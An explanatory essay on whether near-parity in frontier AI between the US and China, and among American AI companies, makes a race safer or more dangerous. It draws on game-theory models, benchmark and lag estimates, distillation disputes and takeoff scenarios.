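# Does near-parity in frontier AI between rival powers make a race safer or more dangerous?

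## The question and the terms it uses

Near-parity in artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which no party leads by enough to be sure of staying ahead. The parties are rival states, chiefly the United States and China, and the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given date. Researchers and officials disagree about whether near-parity makes a race between these parties safer or more dangerous.

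One view is that near-parity makes a race safer, because when several parties have about equally strong systems, the benefits spread, nobody can dominate, and coming second does less harm. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has defended competition on such grounds. The opposing view is that a close rival, whether just ahead or just behind, pushes each party to cut safety work for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early and influential model of that pressure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are neck and neck.

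Rival powers can be close in AI capability without racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor races when its decisions about frontier AI are aimed mainly at reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In 2025 they did not think such a race had begun, because governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than AGI.

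### States and companies

Discussions of "the AI race" often conflate two contests, one between states and one between companies. Most of the leading companies are American, so if Anthropic takes the lead from OpenAI, the balance between the United States and China stays the same. The United States could be well ahead of China while its own companies are level with one another.

The contests can also merge. In simulation games of AI development, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). Companies were especially likely to race on their own when governments gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

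Closeness probably affects a race between companies in one country differently from a race between the United States and China. A government can impose the same rule on every developer in its territory, so a company that slows down to comply knows that its domestic rivals must slow down too. No authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other kept it.

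Companies and states also stand to lose different things. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that would lose only their future profits in a disaster. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and they note that restraint would be easier if the players also counted losses to society. A state does count some of those losses, but it also fears, in a form no company does, that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first and rank being at an adversary's mercy among the worst outcomes, alongside human extinction. States also have missiles they could use against a rival, which companies do not.

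Companies in one country draw largely on the same chips, engineers and investors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Two countries have largely separate pools, so this mechanism may not carry over to them. Even for companies, the effect of closeness is unsettled. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell and colleagues suggested only that close frontrunners might make it harder for companies to act together.

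Much of the formal work on states leaves out competition within each country. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that countries direct what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single player and list the omission of games among actors inside it as a limitation. A finding about two evenly matched countries in such a model does not necessarily apply to several evenly matched companies in California.

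### Four risks

Four kinds of danger are at issue. The first is an accident or loss of control, in which people could no longer constrain a powerful system and the harm would fall on the developer and its rivals alike. The second is war, which could start if one state attacked a rival's AI project to avoid falling under the rival's power. The third is concentration of power, which is a danger even when the technology works as intended. Katzke and Futerman expect the few people in control of a superintelligence to hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. The fourth is misuse by third parties. Abraham and colleagues give the example of non-experts making new weapons of mass destruction.

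Parity can lower one of these risks while raising another. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which it makes war somewhat less likely but loss of control more likely. They ask when the United States could race to superintelligence without serious risk of a Chinese attack, and one of their answers is that China would have to believe it had a good enough chance of winning. But a race that close would absorb nearly all of each side's resources, leaving no time for safety.

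Whether parity reduces the risk of concentrated power depends on which rivals are evenly matched. Parity between the United States and China may stop either from dominating the other, but it does nothing to stop a small group from dominating its own country. Parity among several companies within one country might prevent that. It would also make misuse harder to prevent, since each company would have a model that someone could steal or that the company could release as open weights (publishing the model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it). Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether parity makes a race safer, if one fears war most and the other fears loss of control.

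### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The leader is the party with the most capable AI at a given time, and the follower is the party behind it. The distance between them can be measured in at least three ways. The capability gap is the difference between them on some scale of capability, such as a benchmark score. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current level of capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving.

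Suppose a leader scores 78 on some test, a follower scores 60, and the leader passed 60 nine months ago. The capability gap is 18 points and the calendar lag is nine months. The follower is gaining six points a month, three times the leader's pace, because it can copy methods the leader had to invent. At that rate it would reach the leader's current score in three months, which is its catch-up time. If a chip shortage then cut the follower's progress to one point a month, its catch-up time would rise to 18 months, but the gap and the lag on that day would not change.

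In this example, a leader can stop and test its system for three months, not nine, without losing first place. Estimates of today's distance often give the number of months China is behind the United States. That number is normally a calendar lag, which doesn't determine the catch-up time. The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the leader sped up to six points a month and the follower stayed nine months behind, the gap would grow from 18 points to 54. Something like this could happen in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and progress accelerates.

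Authors also define the gap differently. Fudenberg and Koh define it as the difference between two companies' capabilities. Roussel and colleagues include computing power, research progress and national income, so their gap is closer to a forecast of who would win than to a measure of who is ahead.

Rivals also cannot see the true gap between them, so they act on the gap they believe exists. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company's newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. They find that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may reach different conclusions about the balance between them.

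### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Arguments about whether rivals will race or hold back usually rest on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

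The usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out this case to argue against it. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and a promise to pause gives little assurance because each side would gain by breaking it.

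In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side would pause if it were sure that the other would. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence has this form. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium because a side that races against a paused rival gets 2 instead of 10. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a side that pauses while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1.

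Which game applies depends on the payoffs, and closeness affects this in some models but not others. Abraham and colleagues compare what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone with the shared loss from the risk this creates. Let A be the value of developing AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a cautious country beats a hurrying one, and c the loss from the risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma (they call it a coordination game) when it is smaller. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain from hurrying is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a trust dilemma if c is 3. The two countries are identical, so the model describes parity and cannot show whether a lead would make the race safer or more dangerous.

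A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws a similar division using the probability of doom, meaning a misaligned superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once that probability passes 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Because the post assumes that a side building alone always reaches superintelligence first, the threshold does not depend on either side's odds of winning a mutual race. On this account, how close the rivals are does not affect which of the two games they are in.

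Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, with a probability that depends on the capability gap. If racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is low, their formulas give two exactly equal states a prisoner's dilemma when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a trust dilemma, and above that each state would pause whatever the other did. So even in this model, parity alone does not determine which game the states are playing, because that also depends heavily on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

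Some versions fall between the two games or outside both. At one point in their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs for racing so that a lone racer gets 3, the same as each side gets from mutual pausing, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is correct in the strict sense, but the tie does little to discourage racing, which still never does worse than pausing and does better if the rival races. In another game, called Deadlock, both players prefer racing together to pausing together. The game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form in any single round. Over the whole race, it becomes a dilemma only when the maximum risk of disaster a player can accumulate exceeds about 13 percent.

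A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still lead rivals to race. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyze, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too, even if both would have preferred to go slowly.

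## How close the leading powers and companies are

The best American models have stayed ahead of the best Chinese ones on broad measures of ability since 2023, usually by about four to nine months. They score almost the same on some popular tests, and commentators have declared more than once that the two countries are level.

### Scores on tests

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It tracks tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects. According to a summary by AlgeriaTech, the best American model led the best Chinese model on MMLU by 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 and by 0.3 points a year later. On MMMU, whose questions include images, the lead shrank less, from 13.5 points to 8.1.

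Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". The two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

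A percentage is a poor way to express this difference, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and it predicts how often one model will beat the other. A lead of 39 points implies that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. That lead implies that voters preferred GPT-4's answer about 85 percent of the time, so the gap on Arena has shrunk a great deal. But Arena measures what voters like, and two models can please voters almost equally while differing widely on tasks few voters could judge.

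In more recent scores, the size of the American lead depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the lead on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. The Business Times, in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), gives the October scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's, and adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In late November the gap was 28 percent on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The firm had just changed its methods, but Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, notes that this lowered Chinese scores only slightly.

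### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. US models have set every record on that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This contradicts Stanford's statement that the lead changed hands, most likely because Epoch's index is based on solved problems rather than votes, which Arena uses.

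Other estimates are similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated a lag of three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation. By November, Tom's Hardware estimated that the lag might reach nine months.

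The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of five points and a seven-month lag to about nine. In December 2025 the top American score was 154.0 and the top Chinese score was 145.3, a gap of about nine points, which is consistent with a seven-month lag. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Alibaba's Qwen3, one of the best Chinese models of that year, runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which is about five months of progress. Because of this uncertainty, estimates of a six-month lag and an eight-month lag may be compatible.

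Epoch AI found that the best score among AI models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower seven months behind today is therefore nearly twice as far behind in capability as one with the same lag in 2023.

The lag of open models behind closed ones is different from China's lag behind the United States, though people often treat them as the same because many Chinese companies publish their strongest models as open weights. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points. At 15 points a year, four months of progress would be only five points, but a four-month lag and an eight-point gap can both be right because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model jumps from 150 to 158 in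 January and an open model reaches 151 in May. The open model is four months behind, since a closed model first passed 151 in January, but it is seven points short.

A four-month lag for open models suggests that China was closer in 2026 than its seven-month average since 2023, because most of the year's strongest open models were Chinese. But CAISI, which uses different tests, estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, also an open model. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether China gained ground.

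The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in cyberattack ability by four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the two ends of the range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gave the second test less weight because it had few such networks. It also warned against applying the figures to other abilities, or assuming that open models would soon match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

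### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first of two Chinese releases that changed how close people thought the race was. Stanford HAI found that it briefly matched the top American model that February. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3, which appeared a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as much computing to train and scored slightly lower (138.7 against 139.3). But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

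The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, behind those two models, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and Axios (2026) headlined its report *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce.

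K3 was well behind the strongest American models on harder tests. On the most difficult level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 was also asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. K3 was still capable of harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

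In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He put the model at least four months behind and guessed six, adding that "the months are denser now". On this evidence, K3 continued an existing trend, even though opinion changed abruptly.

Opinion about the US lead over China changed repeatedly within a few months. In May, The Decoder (2026) reported CAISI's results under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July the lead was said to be gone, in October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low, and in November China was again thought to be slipping. The researcher Zilan Qian, who spoke to people in Washington, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models behind, while many Americans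 still believed that China was catching up or winning. She attributes this partly to anxiety, and partly to people confusing frontier capability with advantages in electricity, talent or data that do not produce it. Since rivals act on the gap they believe exists, a mistaken belief could affect a race as much as a real change in the gap would.

### How often the lead changes among companies

Competition among American companies is tighter. The table lists each model that took the record from another company's model during 2025, with the best Chinese score at that date, based on Epoch AI's scores.

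| Date | New record holder | Score | Best Chinese score by then | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 139.3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 |
| April | OpenAI, o3 | 146.8 | 139.3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 7 |
| July | xAI, Grok 4 | 147.4 | 141.8 (DeepSeek-R1, May version) | 6 |
| August | OpenAI, GPT-5 | 150.0 | 145.3 (Alibaba, Qwen3) | 5 |
| November | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 145.3 (Alibaba, Qwen3-Max) | 9 |

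Between March and November the record passed from one company to another four times, and no company kept it for more than about three and a half months. One of those changes is doubtful, because Grok 4's margin over o3 was well within the uncertainty of the scores. At the end of the year OpenAI was two points behind Google, or less than two months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic was four points behind, or about three months. China was about seven months behind.

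The order kept changing in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena in March, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was far ahead of it in CAISI's tests a few weeks later. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in July, and its successor Fable 5.2 led in November. These rankings use different scales, so the changes can't be meaningfully added up across them, but they suggest that an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company.

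### Why test scores mislead

Developers tune their models to well-known tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, this is standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, including American ones, and many companies buy training data aimed at benchmarks where they are behind. Such tuning can greatly affect estimates of the gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, it looked eight months behind. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it is not neutral, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

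Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 show a milder version of the problem. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. It beat Fable 5 on 12 and lost to it on more, even though Moonshot had picked the tests.

Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on each of three mathematics contests, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Neither model had much room to do better, so those contests could not reveal a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 had a wide lead, with 78 percent to DeepSeek's 44. The tiny difference on MMLU at the end of 2024 probably also arose because the test had become too easy.

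### Distillation

A follower can also raise its scores by learning from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends another model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the companies hid their requests behind intermediaries, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation narrowed the performance gap and cut their costs (ExecutiveGov, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

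China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said that companies everywhere use distillation and that American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review (2026). Neither government denies that distillation is common, and they disagree mostly about whether it is legitimate and how much China depends on it.

If the agencies are right, distillation helps a follower catch up faster but also makes its position fragile. Tom's Hardware reported that by November Anthropic had strengthened its defences and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling without access to the step-by-step reasoning of American models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that Chinese companies can never get ahead because they distil American models (Associated Press, carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026). That would follow only if distillation were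 all they did, and K3's first place in front-end coding suggests that they also make improvements of their own.

### Released and internal models

Nearly all these comparisons cover models that outsiders can use. A developer may have a stronger model that it is still testing or considers too dangerous to release. The real gap between two developers can therefore differ from the visible one.

DeepSeek-R1, for example, was almost certainly further behind OpenAI's best work than public comparisons suggested when it appeared in January 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier but did not release it until April. On Epoch's index, the released version of o3 scores about seven points above R1, or six months of progress at the usual pace, though the December version may have been somewhat weaker. Something similar happened in June 2026. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios,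 2026) described the excitement over GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. At the time, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Chinese companies may also hold models back, so counting unreleased models would not necessarily widen the US lead. But rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access, so a leader that kept its best systems internal would deprive them of their cheapest way to catch up. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the leader was.

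### Money and computing power

The United States has a much larger advantage in resources than in test scores. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though CIW cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. The United States also has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk.

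Chinese and American chips also differ in speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips and memory.

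A 23-fold advantage in investment has so far produced a lead of months, and the comparison between R1 and Grok 3 shows that a company with far less computing power can sometimes match a rival. Resources still matter, because computing power determines how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of a finished model it can use. In a takeoff, the side with more chips could also have more AI systems doing research.

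### Which gap matters for which risk

Misuse by third parties depends mainly on open models, because someone planning a cyberattack needs a model that is good enough and that nobody can monitor or withdraw, whichever country it comes from. The relevant figure for this risk is UK AISI's lag of four to seven months between closed and open models, which is how long network defenders have to prepare before an open model can do what only closed models can do today. The lag matters less once open models are dangerous even while trailing closed ones, and K3's one complete network attack suggests that they already are for small, weakly defended networks.

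The pressure on a company to skimp on safety depends on which rival it is watching. A leading American developer is usually watching another American developer less than three months behind, so a wider lead over China would not relieve most of that pressure. But a government deciding whether its companies can slow down needs to know how long China would take to catch up. That depends on how well distillation works and how scarce chips are, and none of the published estimates measure it.

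The risk of war depends on what each state believes about its rival's hidden AI systems and how capable they will be in a year or two. Benchmark scores of released models are weak evidence of either. One government might see a lag of a few months on today's tests as harmless, while another might find it alarming because it expects AI to speed up AI development.

The important gap for concentration of power is between a company's internal models and its released ones. A company that used a powerful model internally for months before releasing it would have an advantage over its own government and public.

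## Whether close competition lowers the stakes and spreads the benefits

The best-known case for near-parity is a post that David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, published on X on 9 August 2025. He argued that competition between evenly matched companies had made the worst predictions about AI look wrong, and that this competition was good for users and for the United States.

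### Sacks's argument

Sacks said that "Doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, according to the full text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should be impossible if one had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also specializing in areas such as coding or mathematics, so no single model was becoming all-knowing.

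Sacks also quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. Sacks wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and that their rivalry improved all of them, helped America win the AI race and kept any single entity from having control. He didn't name the five, but *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) listed eight companies he might have meant.

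Sacks argued that customers and small companies would benefit too. He claimed that open models provide 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He expected startups to earn money by adapting general models to particular jobs, whereas a single superintelligence would have captured all the value. He also thought people would still have plenty to do, because models could not set their own objectives and someone had to check their work.

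Sacks acknowledged that this could change, and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that today's leaders could lose to a company that does not exist yet, as early search engines lost to Google.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the headline "David Sacks is correct". Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, but thought it was evidence against both the most destructive and the most utopian predictions about AI. He found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing" but did not say why, and his endorsement adds little to Sacks's reasoning.

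### Parity as a check on power

The argument about power does not depend on a takeoff in which AI improves itself. A government could use AI to censor and watch people, and this would be easier if one company owned the only good system. Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was a "marriage of corporate and state power". With several strong companies, a government would have to win over or coerce all of them, and people could leave a company that gave in. In July 2026, the technology analyst Bret Swanson similarly warned in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* that an AI monopoly or duopoly would amplify the dangers of the social-media era, when, in his view, dominant companies worked with government to censor.

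Countries have a similar reason to want more than one supplier. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the British government is now assessing how losing the best American models would harm the country, citing a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. If another country had models almost as good, Washington would have less power over Britain. But the strongest alternative supplier today is China, and depending on China would carry its own risks.

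The number of competing companies is only a rough measure of how dispersed power is. Five evenly matched American companies check one another better than they check the US government, which can give all of them the same order. And if each company ran millions of copies of one or two models, those few models and the few people who set their goals would still shape an enormous number of decisions.

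By Sacks's own account, the number of companies at the frontier has also fallen. On 13 September 2026 he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", whether measured by market share, revenue growth or model capability (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). Thirteen months earlier he had counted five companies. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave the two companies' models the same score, 174, and called the frontier a two-horse race. The leaders were still level, as Sacks had predicted, but there were fewer of them. Two companies can collude more easily than five, and a duopoly was one of the outcomes Swanson had warned against.

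Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running strong models takes so much computing power, but he denies that only one or a few companies will be left. Kahn reports that he also sees open models as a partial remedy at best, since their users need chips too. Sacks wrote in August 2026 that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei had already rejected the choice between the two as too simple. He wants rules that would slow the largest companies and exempt smaller ones.

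Sacks objects that safety rules themselves concentrate power. He expects an approval agency to create long queues, and he accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also argues that regulation would burden newcomers and protect the leading companies. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because restaurants are cheap to open. Few companies could afford to build a frontier model even without rules, which weakens the claim that regulation would be what keeps competitors out.

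### Whether clustering rules out a fast takeoff

Sacks was right that no company had achieved a runaway takeoff by August 2025. If one had, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. This counts against predictions of a takeoff before then. But it is little evidence about whether a takeoff will come later, because companies could be close together beforehand whether or not one is coming.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to show how long the appearance of parity could last. The model's takeoff starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over the takeoff, capability rises from 0 to 1 at an increasing rate, partly because the AI company adds computing power and partly because better AI makes research more productive. With the same computing power,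 research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

Gan sets the length of the takeoff at 18 months. Capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months, so the second half takes about three. With Gan's settings, capability t months into the takeoff is

F(t) = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)).

Suppose a second company follows the same path three months later. The table gives each company's capability, calculated from this formula, as a percentage of the full scale.

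| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 29 | 18 |
| 15 | 49 | 29 |
| 18 | 100 | 49 |

The follower is only halfway when the leader finishes. It stays three months behind throughout, but the capability gap more than quadruples in the last six months. Someone comparing the two companies during the first year would see a gap of less than 12 points and might reasonably conclude that neither was pulling far ahead.

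A follower one month behind would be about 75 percent of the way when the leader finished. A follower seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023, would be about 25 percent of the way. Even in a longer takeoff of 36 months, with the other settings unchanged, a company three months behind would be only about 58 percent of the way when the leader finished.

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI eventually makes research ten times as fast. If better AI didn't make research more productive, and only computing power grew, the follower three months behind would be at 75 percent instead of 49. So the disagreement with Sacks is largely about how much AI will speed up AI research, and benchmark scores alone can't settle that.

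The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but in reality followers copy, and Gan's full model includes this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. This is a better reason to expect continued parity than companies' closeness in 2025, because it explains why they were close. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI systems might find much more efficient ways to train their successors, which could let a leader pull away despite diminishing returns.

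Sacks has since acknowledged a contrary claim. In his September 2026 post, he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they had "claimed the lead is widening because of recursive self-improvement" (AI helping to build better AI), and added that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. The companies may be exaggerating, since they gain from looking unbeatable. But if a takeoff were beginning, the first signs would probably appear inside a company, and public rankings might not reflect them for months.

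### Whether winning would be decisive

Even a very large lead might not let the winner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one level of AI capability ahead of a rival would ever give a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. If progress in robotics stays slow, a country with excellent software could still need a long time to build enough of them. It would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

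Rivals would probably also respond to the leader's advantage, perhaps by stealing its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate today's AI companies at two or three on a five-point scale of resistance to theft, and they think reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A desperate state could also sabotage the leader's data centers or fire missiles at them. A takeoff fast enough to produce a huge lead would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win.

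If they are right, coming second is less frightening because the losers could resist together and perhaps catch up later. Sacks would welcome that conclusion, but some of the reasons for it are not reassuring. Theft, sabotage, missile strikes and loss of control of AI would prevent domination, but they would also make the race more dangerous. If the leader cannot dominate, losing the race matters less, but only if the leader does not discover this through a war or a disaster.

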